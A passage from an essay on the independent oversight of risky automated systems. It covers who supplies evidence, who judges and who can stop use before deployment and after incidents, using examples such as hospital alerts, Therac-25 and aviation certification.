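| Supplies the facts | Developers and operators, including results they decided not to use | Developers, operators and people who saw the event, with original logs and messages |
| Judges | Outside reviewers whom a third party assigns and pays | Investigators who had no part in building, approving or using the system |
| Can stop use | The company or the reviewers, with an appeal to a regulator | Any responder at once, with automatic stops for listed events |
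| Fixes the criteria | The reviewers and the company, before they see the test results | The regulator or reviewers, who list the triggers before deployment, while investigators set the scope |

#### Before deployment

The developers should hand over every relevant test, since a reviewer who sees only the successful ones will have access as poor as the hypothetical outsider's. Operators should contribute too. Nurses at the hospital, for example, would know that staff ignore alerts at shift changes, which would not appear in the supplier's figures.

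The reviewers should estimate the risk privately before they read the safety case. They should then hear the insiders' reply, in case a warning has an innocent explanation, such as the loose sensor. The company can also collect anonymous estimates from its own staff and give them to the reviewers. A large gap between the two sets of estimates would be a reason to find out what one side knows that the other doesn't.

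If both the company and the reviewers can block a release, they will catch more dangerous systems but also reject more safe ones. Suppose each misses 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, only 4% of dangerous systems would get past both, but 19% of safe ones would be blocked. An appeal to the regulator could correct some of the mistaken rejections. For a system whose failure would cause little harm, a second veto may not be worth the delay.

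The reviewers and the company should agree on the criteria before anyone has results to defend. If a criterion later turns out to be foolish, the company should be able to propose and explain a change, but the reviewers should decide whether the change applies to the pending release. Some executives ignored their own stopping rules, so people shouldn't have the power to change a rule that would stop their own project.

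Periodic reviews should also have fixed dates. If a review starts only when operators admit a serious fault, they may be less willing to admit one, as happened with some of the lenders who avoided downgrading their borrowers.

#### After an incident

The people closest to the system should act first, because waiting for an outsider could lead to deaths. A nurse should be able to return a ward to manual checks, and an on-call engineer should be able to stop a test, without asking the committee. Some events should stop a test automatically.

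Before a system is restarted after a failure, someone who doesn't depend on it should confirm that the staff have explained the failure or can prevent a similar one without fully explaining it. The Texas hospital restarted its Therac-25 too early because it relied on the manufacturer's assurance. But patients may also come to harm without the system, so the decision to restart shouldn't have to wait for the final report.

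The outside reviewers who approved the system shouldn't lead the investigation. They were independent before deployment, but now they have their own approval to defend, as the FAA does when an aircraft it certified crashes. They can explain what they saw and why they approved the system. Investigators should send their recommendations to whoever decides on future use, and shouldn't have to approve the repaired system themselves.

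Investigators also need to set their own scope and be able to widen it. The outside study of the Hugging Face attack had an agreed scope that left out how staff had responded to earlier warnings. An investigation with this division of roles would treat those responses as part of the incident, and would secure the staff's messages before asking them for explanations.

No hospital can do all this for every missed patient. An internal team could investigate the less serious cases, with outsiders re-examining a random sample, including some that the team had dismissed as harmless. The outsiders could come from other hospitals if a regional health authority assigned them, since two hospitals that reviewed each other every year would each have a reason to be lenient.
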